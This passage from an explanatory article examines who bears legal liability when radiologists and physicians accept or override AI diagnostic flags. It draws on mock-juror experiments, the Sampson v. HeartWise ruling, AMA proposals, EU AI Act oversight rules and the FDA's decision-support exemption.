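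| Maker | Probably little, unless the display hid or confused the warning | Was the design defective, a warning missing or the advertised accuracy exaggerated? |

A hospital may also have to pay for the negligence of physicians it employs, even if it did nothing wrong itself.

Overriding a "bleed" label can be reasonable because false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If 5% of patients have a bleed, only about a third of the flags from a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity are right. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 12 of 65 radiologists agreed that false alarms from their bleed detector were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and only two trusted the detector when it conflicted with their first impression.

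A correct override harms nobody, so it doesn't lead to a lawsuit. A jury therefore hears about the one accurate flag that the radiologist rejected, but not about the many false flags the radiologist also rejected.

### The stored decision as evidence

If the hospital stores decisions as AIRA proposes, the patient's lawyers could find out what the AI flagged, who rejected it and when. In a US lawsuit, each side can generally demand relevant records from the other before trial. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions already keep permanent records of AI findings in the image archive.

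In a lawsuit over a missed abnormality, a stored AI flag would probably help the patient. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once jurors have been shown an abnormality and can see it themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. An AI's mark shows jurors exactly where to look, and its time stamp proves that the warning was available before the injury.

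The radiologist's best protection is to write down why she rejected the AI's flag. A note such as "AI flag reviewed: calcification, unchanged since 2024" shows that she examined the spot and why she disagreed. AIRA's "rejected" status shows only that she disagreed, so she would have to put the reason in her report.

A stored confirmation is weak evidence of how carefully a clinician looked at a scan, especially if the software counts unmarked findings as accepted. The time stamps could count against her, for example if she signed four seconds after opening the scan.

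The records could also be used as evidence against the hospital. If they show that radiologists had rejected more and more of the AI's findings for six months, the hospital would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a fault. If the final report overwrites the AI's original findings, both sides may lose evidence they need.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested how an AI's answer affects the blame a radiologist receives, and published the experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 lay people judged two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient later died.

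The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either did or didn't learn how often the AI was wrong.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had found an abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the chest case. The shares were lower when the AI had missed it too. Both Bettelheim and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* report that they were also lower when participants knew the AI's error rate. Jurors who know that many flags are false alarms can see why a careful radiologist might reject one.

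The radiologist who overrode the right label would therefore be in more legal danger than the one who confirmed the wrong label, although both missed the same bleed. A physician who knows this has a reason to follow the AI. Suppose *p* is the probability that the AI's label is right, and *L* is the probability of losing a lawsuit after a mistake. To keep her legal risk as low as possible, she should override only if

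*p* · *L*(override) < (1 − *p*) · *L*(confirm)

If wrong overrides and wrong confirmations were equally risky for a clinician, she would override any label she thought was more likely wrong than right. If she would lose 73% of cases after a wrong override and, say, 50% after a wrong confirmation, she would override only labels with less than a 41% chance of being right. She would confirm a label she thought had a 45% chance of being right, even though she believed it was probably wrong.

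In practice, the clinician can also order another test. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine because extra scans cost money and make patients anxious.

#### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026, the same group published *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* in *Nature Health*. This second experiment tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. According to the abstract, 282 participants read about a missed brain bleed. As in the example above, the AI had flagged the bleed and t-PA made it worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result in one version, and both before and after seeing it in the other.

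*How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) reports that participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading. This is a relative increase, like a rise from 50% to almost 75%.

The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so participants were apparently judging how much care she had taken, which is sensible in a negligence case. But the experiments on reading order found little evidence that an independent first reading helps clinicians catch an AI's errors. Hospitals might therefore adopt double reading for legal protection without making patients much safer. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer and each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

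These figures don't predict what real juries would do. Participants read a short summary and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and then deliberate together. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, but the results could still affect those settlements, since lawyers decide what to offer partly by guessing what a jury would do.

### Lay jurors and medical experts

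In Germany, judges decide malpractice cases and rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts. Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether physicians are more forgiving than lay people of a doctor who overrides an AI, in a study of 1,202 US lay people, 1,358 German lay people and 248 German physicians.

Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician had consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision.

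| AI's recommendation and physician's response | US lay people | German lay people | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

The physicians were more lenient overall, but they marked a colleague down for rejecting standard advice by about as much as the US lay people did (0.72 and 0.71 points). Whether a physician accepted or rejected non-standard advice made no significant difference in any group. The US results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a March 2020 experiment that used the same scenario.

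A physician who rejects standard advice is going against both the AI and normal practice, so the first two rows can't show how much of the penalty is for disagreeing with the AI. In the last two rows, the AI's advice departs from normal practice, and whether the physician accepted or rejected it hardly mattered. This finding is fairly weak for the German physicians, because the data are compatible with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting the non-standard advice, almost as large as the difference for standard advice.

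The average rating was also above the midpoint of the scale in every row, so participants tended to find even the least popular decision reasonable. Bernstein's participants, by contrast, mostly sided with the patient. The two experiments asked different questions about different kinds of mistake. The first involved a dose, which is a choice between treatments, while Bernstein's involved a missed bleed that was on the scan and that the AI had pointed out.

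### A ruling on a "normal" result

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI. The closest to one in which a clinician confirmed a wrong label is the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, from May 2023, but the software in that case applied fixed protocols written by a physician rather than machine learning.

In 2015, Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect, went to an Alabama clinic for heart and other tests. The clinic sent measurements from an ultrasound of his heart to HeartWise, the company that had developed the screening programme, and its software reported them as "normal". One of the clinic's physicians reviewed the report, but he testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. Sampson's mother testified that a nurse practitioner in effect told him he was healthy.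 He died 17 days later from a disease of the heart muscle.

His widow sued the company, the clinic and the two physicians who owned it. The lower court had ruled against her without a trial. The Supreme Court reversed part of that decision:

- **Negligence by HeartWise:** the claim failed. She had alleged that someone interpreted the results negligently, and interpreting them was not the company's responsibility. She had not alleged that the company designed the programme negligently.
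- **Fraud by HeartWise:** the claim could go ahead, because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on what the company said about its programme. One brochure promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis".
- **Negligence by the clinic and physicians:** the claim could go ahead, but for a procedural reason. The lower court had dismissed it although nobody had properly presented it for a decision.

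The ruling didn't find anyone liable. Bettelheim (2026) writes in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That explanation fits the negligence claim fairly well but leaves out the fraud claim. A patient who alleged a defective design might do better.

The case also shows how a hospital or clinic can be at fault for using a tool on the wrong patient. A cardiologist who testified for the widow said the programme was built for people in their fifties. He criticised the clinic, not HeartWise, for putting a 29-year-old through it.

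### When the maker should pay

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations. It wants hospitals and others that require physicians to use a particular product to be responsible for the resulting errors. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the AMA's framework targets indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues.

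The AMA has a good argument for shielding physicians from liability when they can't check what the AI did. It gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. But a shield could also make physicians more reluctant to override the AI, because they could blame the product if they confirmed a wrong classification but not if they overrode a correct one. A law could reduce this problem by also protecting physicians who record a reasonable basis for an override.

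The case against the maker should be stronger when no physician reads the result. HeartWise could say that interpreting its report was the clinic's job, but the maker of an autonomous eye test can't say that a primary care physician should have found the disease in the photographs. LumineticsCore's maker accepts liability in a contract with the clinic, but that contract doesn't bind the patient. She could still sue the clinic, for instance for using the test on a patient it isn't authorised for or for failing to arrange a referral.

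Even then, a wrong result doesn't prove that the product was defective. The FDA authorised the eye test knowing that it missed about one in eight people with more than mild retinopathy. If one of those people loses her sight, the maker can argue that the test performed as described. If nobody was at fault, she might receive nothing unless the contract or a compensation scheme covers such errors.

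The EU has made claims against makers easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Patients must show that the software was defective and caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

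### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Some of those safety rules will come from the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act counts AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, which is true of most diagnostic software. The people overseeing it must be able to:

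- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Hospitals have a matching duty under Article 26 to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

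Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but a clinician doesn't have to confirm each classification. Re-reading a sample of an eye test's negative results might be enough. The article also covers what people are able to do, not how often they succeed. The Marburg participants could override every label, yet few noticed that the AI was failing. A maker could add an override button and a warning about automation bias and still sell a product whose errors clinicians rarely catch. Tests with real users and deliberately planted errors would be much better evidence of effective oversight than the button and warning.

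These requirements don't apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. It postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately. These include the triage of emergency patients, so some hospital software may have to comply sooner.

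In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. The Commission could then add similar requirements to the device rules. If lawmakers adopt the reform as proposed, the duty to design for human oversight would depend on those rules. Device law already requires makers to reduce the risk of user error, but it has no list of oversight abilities like the one in Article 14.

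### The US test for decision support

US device law uses the clinician's ability to check a recommendation for a different purpose, which is to decide whether the FDA regulates the software at all. Under a 2016 law, decision support is exempt from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic device.
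2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. To meet the fourth, the software should include a plain-language description of its purpose, data and logic, and should flag missing information that matters to the professional. A program that recommends an antibiotic and shows the guideline, the patient's allergies and her kidney function could qualify, but one that outputs only "high risk" probably couldn't. The agency is also wary of urgent alerts, since a clinician who has to act within minutes may not have time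 to review anything.

Software that analyses medical images fails the first condition, however well its output is explained. The bleed detector is therefore a regulated device, even though a radiologist can look at the same scan. ECG programs also fail because they analyse a signal. A likely justification is that a physician can follow the steps from a laboratory value and a guideline to a recommendation, but not from millions of pixels to the label "bleed". She can only form her own opinion of the image and compare it with the label.

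The exemption is based on the assumption that a professional who can review the basis for a recommendation doesn't need the FDA to review the software. The experiments give some reason to doubt this. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues often gave up a right answer when they thought a cited passage supported the AI's wrong one. Hospitals may therefore need to test exempt software carefully, since no regulator has checked it before sale.

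The exemption also doesn't settle who is liable. A physician can be negligent when using an exempt program, and FDA clearance of a regulated program doesn't make it reasonable to accept every label it produces. According to Bettelheim, the FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework, while the device makers' trade group wants the agency to keep its current approach for generative AI.

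### Should the physician own the decision?

UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a commentary by two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, who argue that accountability is the part of a doctor's job that AI can't take over. They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But a diagnosis doesn't determine what to do next, because patients differ in their other illnesses, circumstances and the risks they are willing to take.

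An AI may correctly find that an 85-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, and a guideline may recommend an anticoagulant. But if she falls every month and fears a bleed more than a stroke, her physician may reasonably advise against it. Parsons and Rodman think that someone has to answer for departing from the standard advice, and that a person who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

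The opposing view is that a required signature often assigns blame to someone who had no real chance of detecting the fault. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, whom Bettelheim quotes, wrote that people seem to control the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". Physicians interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* similarly complained that they expected to remain responsible despite having no control over how developers build the systems. One wanted developers to share the responsibility but doubted they would.

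#### Does responsibility make physicians more careful?

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested part of the first view. They randomly assigned 96 physicians in China to four equal groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases. After giving a first answer to each case, they saw advice from the language model GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer if it differed from the advice.

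| What physicians were told about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when the physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points worse to 10 points better. Reminding them at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7). Physicians with equal responsibility scored lower than the control group, but the difference was not significant.

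This result is evidence against the idea that a signature alone makes physicians check more carefully. It is weaker evidence against Parsons and Rodman, because the physicians in the experiment could not harm a patient or be sued. The cases also came from a licensing exam and had one correct diagnosis, whereas Parsons and Rodman are mainly concerned with decisions that have no single correct answer.

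The benefit of the reminders is also hard to interpret, because physicians who received them changed their answers more often than the control group, and Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right. The reminders may have made physicians think harder, or made them more willing to accept advice that was usually good. The group with equal responsibility also changed its answers more often and did no better, so deference alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

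#### What each view gets right

Malpractice law supports Parsons and Rodman in one respect: it judges a physician's decision by the circumstances, which allows for the doctor who advises against the anticoagulant. They also say that a clinician truly owns a decision only if she still reasons about it. A radiologist who signs eleven scans in a few minutes doesn't meet that condition, so their argument doesn't justify holding her responsible for the software's errors.

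The second view is strongest for faults that no single case reveals. A physician can't see from a normal ECG whether the AI is right about past atrial fibrillation, or tell from ten patients that a software update has made a program less accurate. In principle, she isn't negligent if no careful physician would have noticed the fault, but she may still have to defend a lawsuit, and Bernstein's results suggest that lay jurors are harsher when the AI was right. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability because they can monitor many cases at once.

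But the second view doesn't excuse every missed error. The bleed in the opening example was on the scan, and finding bleeds is a radiologist's job with or without AI. If a careful radiologist would have seen it, the AI's wrong label is a poor excuse for missing it.

Opinion among radiologists and patients is closer to shared responsibility than to holding one party solely responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of European radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, patients could name more than one party to hold accountable for a wrong diagnosis, and 76% chose the hospital, 70% the radiologist and 55% the developer.

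A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party could have known and changed. The physician would answer for examining the scan and for the treatment she agreed on with the patient, the hospital for choosing and monitoring the software, and the maker for its design and its claims. Courts in many places can already divide responsibility roughly this way, but only if the patient's lawyers sue the right parties and can obtain the records. A patient who sues only the physician who signed may never learn that the hospital had six months of warnings.
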